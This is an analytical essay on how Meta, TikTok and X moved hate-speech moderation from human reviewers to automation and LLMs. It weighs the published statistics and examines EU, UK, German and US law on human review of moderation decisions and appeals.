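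Facebook's hate speech removals rose from 9.6 million in the first quarter to 22.5 million in the second. The missing reviewers may have had little to do with the increase because, according to AdExchanger (2020), Facebook was also extending its automation to more languages, including Spanish and Burmese. On Instagram, the proactive detection rate, the share of removed posts that the company found before a user reported them, rose from 44.5% to 84.2%.

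Appeals don't help in judging those removals, because Facebook had so few reviewers that it often couldn't offer an appeal. The number of appeals therefore fell regardless of how many mistakes it made. Removals also fell for posts about suicide and self-injury, where Facebook relied more on human reviewers. Outsiders can't tell whether users saw less hate speech, because the company didn't publish a figure for its prevalence until later that year.

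### Meta stops looking for most hate speech

Meta's next big change, in January 2025, reduced automation. The company cut back its scanning of posts for hateful conduct, bullying and threats, and relied more on users to report such posts. It kept scanning for what it considered the most severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would "catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts.

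Meta loosened its hate speech rules at the same time. According to GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes*, company talking points list "trans people don't exist" and "immigrants are criminals" among the statements users may now post.

Removals for hateful conduct fell steeply. The table combines figures from Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at Antisemitism Royal Commission*, which covers an Australian public inquiry, and Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025).

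| Period | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---:|---:|
| October to December 2024 | 5.8 million | 7.4 million |
| January to March 2025 | 3.4 million | |
| July to September 2025 | 1.2 million | 2.0 million |

The drop is 79% on Facebook and 73% on Instagram. Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, told the inquiry that he didn't know how much of it came from the switch to user reports. He called the earlier approach "the gold standard" but said that it carried a significant risk of over-enforcement and that it had stopped some Jewish users from speaking out against antisemitism. His claim about Jewish users is plausible because classifiers often mistake counter-speech for hate. He also accepted that Meta may now leave up posts that nobody reports.

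Reports help only if the platform then makes the right decision. The inquiry heard of at least four antisemitic posts that Meta first found to be within its rules and removed only after a request to reconsider.

Meta presents the change as a success because it made fewer enforcement mistakes. It said they had halved in the United States by the first quarter of 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. This benefited the people whose posts stayed up. But a company that removes half as many posts with the same precision also makes half as many wrong removals. Facebook's spam removals, for example, fell from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter. So the figures don't show that Meta got better at telling hateful posts from harmless ones.

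### Did users see more hate speech?

A Meta spokesman told AFP that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", in a story The Star carried as *Watchdog* (2026). Meta's figures for the first half of 2026 were generally steady, with two exceptions, neither of which was hateful conduct.

Measured prevalence can hold steady after a platform loosens its rules even if people see more hateful posts. Suppose 20 of every 100,000 views went to posts that broke the old rules, and the new rules allow a quarter of that material. If nothing else changed, measured prevalence would fall to 15. If Meta still measures 20, views of posts that break even the looser rules have risen by a third. These figures are invented, and the real effect of the rule change could be much smaller, but the published trend isn't enough to determine its size.

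The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reached a very different conclusion by looking at one exposed group, members of the US House of Representatives. It collected nearly eight million Facebook comments directed at 100 of them, half from each party, in the six months before and after the change. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026) gives the counts, from which the last two columns are calculated.

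| | Before | After | Change in number | Change in share of comments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | × 2.5 | |
| Hateful comments | 6,900 | 30,000 | × 4.3 | × 1.7 |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | × 4.2 | × 1.7 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | × 2.5 | × 1.0 |

The headlines reported the fourfold rise in hateful comments, which is the figure that matters to a politician reading them. But it is too high as a measure of moderation, because the lawmakers received two and a half times as many comments overall, probably in part because Meta had begun recommending more political posts. The share of comments that were hateful rose by about 70%, and the share that were bullying didn't change.

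Two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, classified the comments, and a manual check found them about 79% accurate. That figure presumably refers to the comments they flagged, since a model that was wrong about 21% of all eight million comments would have flagged far more. If the models were equally accurate in both periods, their mistakes would inflate both counts but not change the ratio between them. However, the study has no comparison group, and the second period began as a new president took office, so the 70% increase could reflect angrier politics as well as weaker moderation.

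The Jerusalem Post (2025) reports that the ADL counted antisemitic comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress and also found an increase, nearly fivefold, in early 2025. This too is a change in number, so it would help to know what share of all comments were antisemitic.

Meta's figure and the CCDH's can both be right. Prevalence averages over everything people view on Facebook, so a surge in the comments under a hundred politicians' posts would barely change it.

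None of this shows what happens when AI replaces reviewers. According to Ynetnews, automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reports that Meta cut back automated enforcement in three areas, which were violence and incitement, hateful conduct, and bullying and harassment. Public reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million, so users made up for very little of the lost automated detection. Some of the missing 17.8 million removals would have been mistakes, and others would have been of posts that the new rules allow. Still, if hate speech did increase on Facebook in 2025, the most likely cause among Meta's decisions is the cutback in automated enforcement.

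### Language models take over the review queue

Meta was giving LLMs work that reviewers used to do. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, it said that LLMs were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas, and that it used them to take posts out of review queues when the posts were very likely harmless. If an LLM wrongly clears a hateful post, the post stays up.

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps "over the next few years" and depend less on outside vendors. These vendors include Accenture, which Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names as a supplier of human moderators.

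In June the Financial Times reported that LLMs had replaced about half of all human review requests at Meta, and that the company planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Summaries of the report differ on when LLMs reached the halfway mark. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) gives it as already reached by June 2026, while The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025. If The Decoder is right, Meta had replaced half of these reviews before it announced the change to AI review.

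A "review request" is a post that the system would once have sent to a person. These are the doubtful and disputed cases, since older software already handled the clear ones. Having AI handle 90% of them is therefore a bigger step than automating 90% of removals, which Meta may have done years ago for some policies.

The models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions, including decisions on appeals, according to heise online. This should work well where reviewers were careful, but the model may also learn the mistakes of those who weren't, such as the two who removed the wampum belt. With fewer reviewers, Meta will also have fewer decisions about new slurs and events to learn from. Meta has also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Test results for one model don't carry over to another, even if both receive the same policy.

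One Meta insider told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there isn't enough oversight for such a rapid rollout. Other staff complained that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta denies. In November, employees told the Guardian that the systems misread context, particularly in languages other than English, and that "skeleton teams" were left to deal with the consequences.

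Accounts of Meta's staff cuts differ. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, writes that some teams have half or two-thirds of their former staff left. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports cuts of half or two-thirds, which would leave the worst-hit teams with a third of their former staff.

Anonymous employees can describe kinds of failure that outsiders never see, but a few examples don't establish an error rate, and people watching colleagues lose their jobs may notice the AI's mistakes more than its successes. Some of what they describe isn't about the model's accuracy. One employee repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that the teams no longer existed. A more accurate LLM would reduce the number of such problems, but employees would still have no one to contact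 about those that remained.

### Meta's case for AI

Meta has responded to critics by saying that the new systems are better than the reviewers they replace. In its latest tests, the systems on average made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against violating content and found 10% more actual violations.

That would be a useful gain because it would reduce both kinds of error, which moving a threshold can't do. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 rightly and 100 wrongly. If "mistakes" means wrong removals, the AI would remove 990 rightly and 87 wrongly, and precision would rise from 90% to about 92%.

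The new systems also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. Meta previously covered about 80 languages. Meta says the systems can adapt quickly to slang, coded words and the meanings of emoji, and that it can add capacity in any language as needed. Quickly adding reviewing capacity might have mattered a great deal during the violence in Ethiopia or Myanmar, since no company can hire and train hundreds of Tigrinya or Burmese speakers in a week. People also shouldn't have to do repetitive reviews of graphic material if a machine can, and AI would take over that work.

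Meta proposes to switch to AI gradually. It says it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, deploys the system only after it has consistently outperformed current methods, and keeps monitoring it afterwards. People still make the highest-risk decisions.

Meta has published results in several areas:

- One system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught.
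- User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%.
- Another system caught twice as much sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits to LLMs.

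The last result is probably the most persuasive, since it concerns what users saw and not performance in a test. The Financial Times reported that Meta expected to save billions a year, but Meta disputes that cost is the motive. A company can also save money by doing something better, so it would be unreasonable to dismiss all this as a pretext for cutting costs.

### From scams to hate speech

None of those examples concerns hate speech, and there are reasons to expect hate speech to be harder to judge. Meta's example of an account takeover involved a new location, a changed password and an edited profile. Each is harmless alone, but software is good at combining such signals. Whether a shop belongs to the brand on its logo is a question of fact, and someone can establish the answer later, when the customers' money disappears, but no later event will show whether the bus post was an attack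 or a complaint.

The 13% figure is an average, and hate speech could be a small part of it. Suppose reviewers make 100 mistakes in a test, five of them on hate speech, and the AI makes 87, ten of them on hate speech. The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many on hate speech.

Infobae (2026) notes that the published accounts don't explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included. To show how well the system moderates hate speech, the results would need to cover hateful conduct separately and give wrong removals and missed posts for each language. They would also need separate figures for quotation, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs, because the system could get worse at handling these while its overall score improved.

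Meta's result also depends on how it chose the posts. If it tested only posts that software had already flagged, the "10% more violations" figure leaves out coded hate that was never flagged. If hate speech made up a much larger share of the sample than of the platform, the test would inflate the AI's precision, as in the earlier benchmarks.

If experienced reviewers decided the right answers after seeing the AI's verdict, they may have drifted towards it, as annotators did with GPT-4's labels. If they hadn't seen it, their judgement is a reasonable standard, though still debatable on posts that divide opinion.

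Finally, the AI has to beat Meta's "current methods", which include outsourced reviewers working fast, often on posts from regions they don't know. An AI could easily do better than these reviewers but worse than one who has a minute per post, sees the full thread and knows the dialect. Comparing the AI with current methods makes sense for a company choosing between it and the workforce it has, but doesn't show that the AI is better than people could be. The gap between the two kinds of reviewer may be largest on hate speech.

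Language coverage needs the same scrutiny, because a model can accept a language and still judge it badly, as PolyGuard did with romanised Hindi. Meta's 98% figure describes reach, so employees' complaints about quality in languages other than English don't contradict it. Even a mediocre LLM might be an improvement in a language where Meta previously had no classifier and two reviewers.

Few independent tests compare LLMs with trained reviewers. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) comes from Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos. On 1,500 videos, its human moderators had an F1 score of 0.98, while the best AI model scored 0.91 at a small fraction of the cost. The models are now old, and the videos dealt with subjects such as drugs and armed conflict, so the test is weak evidence of how a current model would compare on hate speech. The German study of TikTok comments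 used crowdworkers rather than trained reviewers. The test of GPT-5.1 on tweets compared it with annotators' agreed labels, which doesn't show how often a single reviewer would have been right.

### One removal in eleven

Meta's precision figures are another check on the new systems. At the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, meaning that roughly 9% of removals on Facebook and 8% on Instagram were wrong.

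Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that these figures come from people labeling samples of removed posts. The samples cover several languages and most kinds of enforcement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, over 90% for Facebook and over 87% for Instagram. Precision has therefore held steady or improved while LLMs took on more of the work. It would probably have fallen if the new systems were severely damaging moderation across the board.

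Meta prefers to say that it wrongly removes fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. That is also true, but the rate looks tiny because the total includes posts that are hardly ever at risk, such as holiday photos. Someone who often writes about racism, and quotes it, faces a much higher risk than the average user. Meta still counted more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nightingale, a reporter for The Post Millennial.

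Facebook's overall precision figure is nearly useless for judging its hate speech removals. If 36.5 million wrong removals were about 10% of the total, Facebook removed some 365 million items that quarter, and only 1.2 million of them, about a third of 1%, were for hateful conduct. Even if all of those had been wrong, they would have lowered overall precision by no more than a third of a percentage point.

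Nor does precision count the hate speech that Meta missed, which is the more pressing worry now that the company searches less for it.

Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. Meta disclosed that a bug in the last quarter of 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals, but it didn't say which system had the bug. A tired reviewer makes a few dozen bad decisions in a day, while a fault in widely used software can affect millions of posts before anyone switches it off.

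### TikTok and X

TikTok also relies heavily on automation, but it told the Australian inquiry that it tends to remove potentially harmful posts proactively, to "err on the side of caution". In August 2025 it announced plans that put several hundred British trust and safety jobs at risk, and said that automation already handled more than 85% of its removals. It was also moving work to other offices and outside contractors, so a change in quality could come from the new reviewers as easily as from the AI.

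X cut staff without automating much hate speech moderation. Australia's online safety regulator reported in January 2024 that, since Elon Musk bought the company, X had cut its trust and safety staff by about 30% worldwide and roughly halved the number of moderators it employed directly. It also responded 20% more slowly to user reports of hateful posts. X's record is therefore better evidence of what happens when a platform has fewer reviewers than of what happens when it replaces them with software. The problems also began before the cuts, since many hateful tweets from September 2022 were still online five months later.

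### Telling the causes apart

The companies made several changes that can push the same figures in different directions:

| Change | Removals | Hate speech left up |
|---|---|---|
| Less automated searching | Fall | Rises |
| Looser rules | Fall | Falls by the new rules, rises by the old |
| Fewer reviewers, no replacement | Fall or come later | Rises, or stays up longer |
| LLMs in place of reviewers | Depends on the model and threshold | Depends on the model and threshold |

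The fall in Meta's removals during 2025 fits the first two rows, and the reports of skeleton teams fit the third. Only the fourth row is about whether AI can do a reviewer's job, and the published hate speech figures provide the least evidence on that question.

More recent European figures are just as hard to interpret. Social Media Today (2026) reports that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in the company's next report. Reports of hate speech on Facebook in the EU fell by about 19% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. People may have posted less hate speech, used Facebook less, as Social Media Today suggests, or stopped reporting hate speech because nothing happened when they did. Malcolm Byrne, an Irish member of parliament, said that in the year after the rule change Facebook had left up every post he reported as hate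 speech. Some of those posts may have been allowed under the new rules.

Meta could separate the effects of its rule changes and its enforcement by taking random samples of content views from before and after January 2025 and having people label each sample under both the old and new rules. If hate speech rose when measured by the old rules but not by the new ones, users are seeing more of what Meta now allows. A rise when measured by the new rules would point to weaker enforcement or to users posting more hate speech.

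Testing the AI itself would take an experiment. Meta could randomly assign a few thousand posts from the hate speech queue to the LLM, to an ordinary reviewer, or to a reviewer with more time and local knowledge. Experts would then judge each decision without knowing which of the three had made it. With the same rules and the same kinds of posts in each group, a difference in error rates would come from who or what did the reviewing. Meta already compares its AI with experienced reviewers, so it may have much of the data.

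## Does a user have a right to a human decision, and does it work in practice?

When an LLM removes a post, the user may be able to make the platform review the decision but can't find out whether a careful reviewer would have left the post up. In the European Union, users have no general right to have a person decide whether a post stays up, but they can complain about the decision, and the platform must not rely on software alone to resolve the complaint. US federal law gives users no right to appeal or to be told why a post was removed.

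### What platforms owe users in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, doesn't forbid automatic removal. In the text published by the Council of the EU, most of a platform's duties to an individual user begin after the platform makes a decision.

If a platform removes or demotes the bus post, Article 17 entitles the author to a statement of reasons. The statement must identify the rule and the facts behind the decision, explain how to challenge it, and disclose any use of automation in finding the post or deciding what to do with it. Under Article 16, the platform must also tell people who report a post as illegal what it decided and whether it used automation.

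Article 20 then gives both the author and the person who reported the post at least six months to complain, free of charge. The platform must give a reasoned answer, and reverse its decision if the complaint shows it was wrong. It must decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not "solely on the basis of automated ...". This is the closest the DSA comes to a right to a human decision, but most small companies are exempt.

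Users can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. They pay little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if the user wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide, but it can't force the platform to comply. Users can go to court as well.

Platforms also have to publish the number of complaints, the median time they took to answer and the number of decisions they reversed. They must report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Under Article 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also break down the accuracy figures by official EU language and report the number and qualifications of their human moderators for each language.

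A breakdown by language could reveal gaps that an average hides. But this duty covers only official EU languages, which don't include Arabic, Hindi or Turkish, although millions of people in the EU speak them. A platform could therefore comply fully without publishing anything about the languages where its models may be weakest.

### When is a decision "solely" automated?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, seems to go further. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right has exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract. Even then, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

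The EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 broadly in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored how likely people were to repay a loan, and banks used the scores to decide whom to lend to. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

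The ruling matters for moderation because it means an automated score can count as a decision even when a person makes the final call. If reviewers almost always follow a classifier's score, the score arguably decides what happens to the post. This is an inference, since the SCHUFA case involved two separate companies and had nothing to do with online speech.

The Ghent Court of Appeal has since applied Article 22 to a case that did involve hate speech. *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* (Stolle, 2024) describes how Meta restricted a Belgian politician's Facebook page in 2021, citing hate speech among other violations. One of the restrictions was a shadowban, which makes a page less visible without removing it. Meta could show human involvement in only one of its sanctions.

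The court found the shadowban unlawful, partly because no person had taken part in the decision and the politician couldn't contest it. It held that reaching fewer people significantly affected someone who depended on spreading political messages, but that the deletion of individual posts did not. On that reading, Article 22 would probably not help the author of the bus post. Some legal scholars disagree, arguing that a removal enforces the contract between the platform and the user and therefore has legal effects.

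The Ghent judges also checked several removals against Facebook's own rules. They found that Meta had wrongly removed a post about a terrorist attack, because the rules didn't prohibit showing such an event to condemn it. So a court can correct the kind of mistake that would take down the bus post, but this correction came about three years after the restrictions began.

### A restriction that lasted five days

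The clearest ruling on what counts as human involvement comes from a case about a filter for child sexual abuse material, not hate speech. In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch user of X (called Twitter in the court papers), shared a news article about criticism of EU plans against such material. X's software detected the Dutch word for child pornography and hid his account from search results. X didn't tell Mekić, who found out from other users. It lifted the restriction five days later, after a further review, again without telling him.

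Mekić demanded to know how X had used his data. X argued that the restriction wasn't an automated decision because people had set the filter's parameters. Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the district court, rejected this argument on 4 July 2024. The test was whether a person took part in the decision to restrict the account, not whether people had built the system. Human involvement would begin only when someone with the authority to change the restriction reviewed it and took all the relevant information into account.

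A company can't satisfy Article 22 just by pointing to staff who write policies and set thresholds, because Article 22 is about the individual decision. Those staff may still have real control over the system, as tracking and tracing allow.

The judgment didn't give Mekić a right to human review before the restriction. Rechtbank Amsterdam accepted that X could restrict an account while it investigated, but faulted the company for not explaining what it had done. It ordered X to disclose the information or pay €4,000 for each day of delay.

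A second ruling under the DSA followed a day later. Golunova (2024) reports in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* that the court found X had broken the law by hiding the account without telling its owner and by failing to provide a proper point of contact. Leerssen (2024) writes in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* that, as far as he knows, this was the first award of damages under the DSA.

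X appealed against the order to disclose the data, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely upheld it in April 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Un tribunal neerlandés obliga a X a revelar uso de datos*. X had to hand over almost everything in its internal log of actions on the account, except employees' names and exact times. The Dutch state secretary for justice played down the wider effect, describing the ruling in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* (Van Bruggen, 2026) as an application of existing law to one set of facts.

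Even though Mekić is a privacy expert, he needed two and a half years to get a full account of a five-day restriction, and few people would go to this trouble over one post. During that time, a Dutch regulator turned down his request for enforcement. Van Bruggen explains that the regulator may give a case lower priority if a civil court is already dealing with it.

### Meeting the duty on paper

The DSA's "not solely" leaves a lot of room. Suppose that a platform receives 1,000 appeals a day. It could handle them in several ways:

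| How the platform decides appeals | Staff time per day |
|---|---:|
| A reviewer spends a minute on each post and its context | 16.7 hours |
| A reviewer confirms or rejects the model's verdict in three seconds | 50 minutes |
| The model decides, and an expert checks 20 of its decisions for a minute each | 20 minutes |
| The model decides alone, under a policy that people wrote | None |

The one-minute review clearly complies, provided the reviewer is qualified and can change the result. Leaving the decision to the model alone almost certainly doesn't, for the same reason X's argument about parameters failed.

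If a reviewer confirms each moderation decision in three seconds, every appeal has a human decision on record. But the bus post has 14 words, and someone who reads four words a second needs three and a half seconds to read the post alone, before looking at the thread or the author's explanation. Under the Amsterdam test, a reviewer who hasn't had time to read the relevant information hasn't supplied human involvement, even if the log shows a human decision. The test doesn't set a minimum time, since a reviewer could properly take only a moment to dismiss an appeal over an unmistakable threat.

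The sample of 20 is harder to classify. Qualified staff supervise the system, but the model alone decides the other 980 appeals. Some legal scholars argue that Article 20 calls for this kind of systematic supervision by knowledgeable staff rather than a large number of reviewers. It might also work better, because an expert who reads 20 decisions carefully could notice that the model keeps rejecting appeals about quoted insults, while a reviewer rushing through 1,000 might not. But the wording of Article 20 refers to the decisions on complaints, and a person whose appeal wasn't in the sample has received only an automated decision. The safest reading is that platforms need both supervision of the system and a person involved in each appeal.

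To tell a real review from a formality, a regulator could ask what reviewers saw, how long they took and whether they had the power to restore the post. It could also plant wrong verdicts among the appeals to see whether reviewers overturn them.

### The AI Act leaves hate speech filters out

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight, but it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and hate speech filters aren't among them. For high-risk systems, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output.

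During the negotiations, the European Parliament tried to expand the high-risk list to include the systems that recommend posts on the largest social networks. The final text left these out too, and relies mainly on the DSA to deal with the risks of AI on large platforms. The European Commission can add uses to the list, but only in areas already covered, such as employment or law enforcement. The extension Dietrich calls for would therefore probably need new legislation.

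### Britain, Germany and the United States

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 also focuses on complaints. People can complain if a platform removes their post as illegal or leaves up a post they consider illegal. The right extends to "affected persons" who don't use the service, including members of a group that a post targets. So a migrant without an account could complain about the bus post.

The Act lets platforms use people, software or both to judge whether a post is illegal. A platform must decide whether it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, including the speaker's state of mind, which would be difficult for the bus post. Codes from Ofcom, the regulator, recommend that large services train their moderators and set targets for speed and accuracy, but they don't require a person to decide every appeal.

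UK privacy law is more explicit about token reviews. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, it has defined a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". A rushed confirmation of an AI's decision might not count as meaningful, but the courts will have to decide what does.

From 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large networks to remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within a week. A 2021 reform let both authors and complainants appeal, and required someone who hadn't been involved in the original decision to review the appeal. That rule called for a second person more clearly than anything in the DSA, which replaced most of NetzDG in 2024.

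In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most lawsuits over what they remove or leave up. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, and also protects platforms. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws from Florida and Texas that limited moderation and required platforms to explain removals. It sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority wrote that choosing which posts to display can be protected expression.

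In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether that protection would still apply if a company used an LLM to determine which content was "hateful" and remove it. If it would not, human involvement could matter in American law too, but for the company's right to moderate rather than the user's right to be heard.

European law doesn't simply treat platforms as public squares either. Dietrich argues that the largest networks have become a "quasi-public forum" in which the right to free expression applies. The Ghent court more cautiously held that the politician couldn't invoke this right directly against Meta, but that the right could influence how judges interpreted Meta's duty to carry out the contract in good faith.

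### Why reversal rates mislead

Platforms and regulators often cite the share of appeals that succeed, as when YouTube reversed half of the removals that users appealed in the spring of 2020. Let *e* be the share of removals that are wrong, *w* the share of wrongly removed posts whose authors appeal, *v* the same share for rightly removed posts, and *c* the share of justified appeals that succeed. If the platform never grants an unjustified appeal, then

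reversal rate = *ewc* / (*ew* + *v*(1 − *e*))

The error rate *e* is only one of four things that affect the result. The table shows some invented cases.

| Removals that are wrong | Authors who appeal: wrong removals | Authors who appeal: right removals | Justified appeals that succeed | Reversal rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 20% | 20% | 100% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 100% | 53% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 25% | 13% |
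| 2% | 20% | 2% | 100% | 17% |

The reversal rate equals the error rate only in the top row, where people appeal equally often whether or not they have a good case and the platform corrects every mistake. More worryingly, in the last two rows the platform that makes fewer mistakes has the higher reversal rate, because it reviews appeals properly. A regulator that favoured the company with the lowest reversal rate would choose the one whose reviewers reject three out of four justified appeals.

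A platform can also lower its reversal rate by making appeals tedious for people with good cases, or by replacing the appeal reviewer with the model that removed the post. Users who don't know they have been shadowbanned can't appeal at all.

Results from the EU's independent dispute bodies have similar problems. The European Commission reported that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Those users cared enough to find an outside body, so their cases are not typical. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies, also decides in the user's favour by default if the platform doesn't send it the disputed post, so a decision overturned this way wasn't necessarily wrong.

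Still, a rate of 52% makes it unlikely that internal appeals catch nearly every mistake. The figure covers all kinds of content, and the rate for hate speech could be higher or lower. Outside bodies also handle very few disputes compared with the millions of posts these platforms remove, so they can help individuals and draw attention to recurring errors but can't replace a good internal appeal.

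### Could a person hear every hate speech appeal?

The usual objection to human review, that there are too many posts, is much weaker for hate speech appeals. Facebook and Instagram removed 3.2 million posts for hateful conduct between July and September 2025. Even if users had appealed every removal and a reviewer had spent a minute on each case, the work would have taken about 53,000 hours, or about 130 reviewers working seven hours a day for 60 working days. At the higher level of removals in late 2024, it would have taken about 520 reviewers.

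The real number of staff would be higher because Meta needs people who know many languages and regions, and because some cases take more than a minute. But most authors wouldn't appeal, which would lower the number. A company of Meta's size could evidently have a person decide each of these appeals, so automating them is a choice about cost or quality.

The reviewer also needs new information. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram were breaking the DSA because their appeal systems didn't seem to let users give explanations or supporting evidence. The finding isn't final, and the company can contest it. But if the Commission is right, a reviewer deciding an appeal over the bus post would see only the same ambiguous words as before.

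### When the platform rejects a report

People attacked in a post need a remedy when the platform leaves it up, though discussions of appeals usually concern people whose posts are removed. On paper, the DSA treats both groups alike. But a person who reports the bus post only for breaking Meta's rules is less certain of a remedy than one who reports it as illegal, because Article 16 covers only reports of illegal content. Article 20 may cover reports based only on Meta's rules, since it mentions decisions "whether or not to remove" a post that breaks the platform's own rules.

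Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened an investigation into X in November 2025, partly to examine whether users can appeal when X refuses to remove a post they have reported. If they can't, they don't have access to the human decision that Article 20 requires.

There are probably far more rejected reports than hate speech removals, so spending a minute on each one would take much more reviewer time than the appeals above. Many reports are also mistaken or malicious. The DSA requires platforms to suspend the processing of reports from people who frequently send "manifestly unfounded" ones, after a warning. This protects reviewers' time, but it could hurt someone who receives a lot of coded abuse if a model doesn't understand the code and rejects every report. The platform has to assess each case before a suspension, including the person's intention where it can, and this is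 a particularly good use of a human reviewer.

Delay also affects the targets of hate speech differently from users whose posts are wrongly removed, because a threat that stays up for 90 days may already have harmed its target. A wrongly removed post can still be restored after 90 days, although the conversation has moved on.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026) describes an extreme example. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face, and called her a "whore" in another post. The journalist complained to people she knew at Meta, who passed the matter to internal teams, which removed only the insult. Meta identified the threats and permanently disabled the account only after a second complaint through the same contacts.

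The first review missed the more dangerous posts, even though people were involved in both reviews. The Oversight Board agreed with the final decision but was seriously concerned that Meta hadn't reviewed the threats promptly. It warned that people without contacts at the company would have had no recourse.

### When the platform disables an account

The Board thought the delay also harmed the account holder, because earlier action would have given him more chances to change his behaviour. Meta had restricted the account ten times, but on Instagram these restrictions only prevented live broadcasts, and there was no intermediate penalty before a permanent ban. Meta also published contradictory thresholds for a 30-day block on posting, with five strikes on one page and ten on another.

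This was the Board's first case about a disabled account. It received more than 750 eligible comments, mostly from users who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their own accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many wrote that they couldn't appeal, or that software seemed to have decided even the appeal. Some had lost contact with friends or customers.

These comments seem to conflict with Meta's statement that people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, but both could be true. Some users may never have reached the final stage, and those who did can't distinguish a person who confirmed the verdict in seconds from a model. People with a grievance are also much more likely to comment, so we can't tell from 750 complaints how often Meta gets these decisions wrong. The complaints do show that users can't tell whether a person reviewed their case, which Meta could fix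 by telling them.

The Oversight Board set out principles for the whole industry, under which companies should give detailed reasons, disclose the role of automation, let users explain their appeals in writing and prioritise human review in "edge cases". These principles do not call for human review of every appeal, and they are open to Dietrich's objection that an AI may not recognise the hard cases.

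The principles aren't formal recommendations, because the case was a pilot. The Board also can't take appeals from users who have lost their accounts, and it heard this case only because Meta referred it.

Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors digital censorship, has tried to count such cases from outside. Infobae, relying on another outlet's description of the organisation's report, gives 657 incidents in 44 countries from January to June 2026, 514 of them on Meta's platforms. Other accounts, and a subheading in the same Infobae article, attribute all 657 to Meta. The correct figure for Meta is probably 514, since 657 appears to be the total for all platforms.

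The group counted 210 incidents on Meta in all of 2025, so the rate rose almost fivefold. The rise could reflect more wrongful restrictions, or more people hearing about the group and sending it their cases. When members of the Dutch parliament asked about a growing number of restrictions on politically active users, the government replied in Officiële bekendmakingen, the official gazette, that it couldn't currently tell whether such restrictions were increasing.

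Repro Uncensored could document a response in only 98 of the 296 incidents with a reported appeal, or about a third. Some users may have received an answer without reporting it. Even for the 98, nobody outside the companies knows whether a person or a model replied.

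## Who checks the whole system when nobody can check every post?

An appeal can correct only one decision, and most users never appeal. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on over 105 million pieces of content, or about 1.1 million a day, not counting spam and fake accounts. Even at 99% accuracy, it would have made about 11,000 mistakes a day. In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) uses these figures to argue that people should judge a moderation system as a whole.

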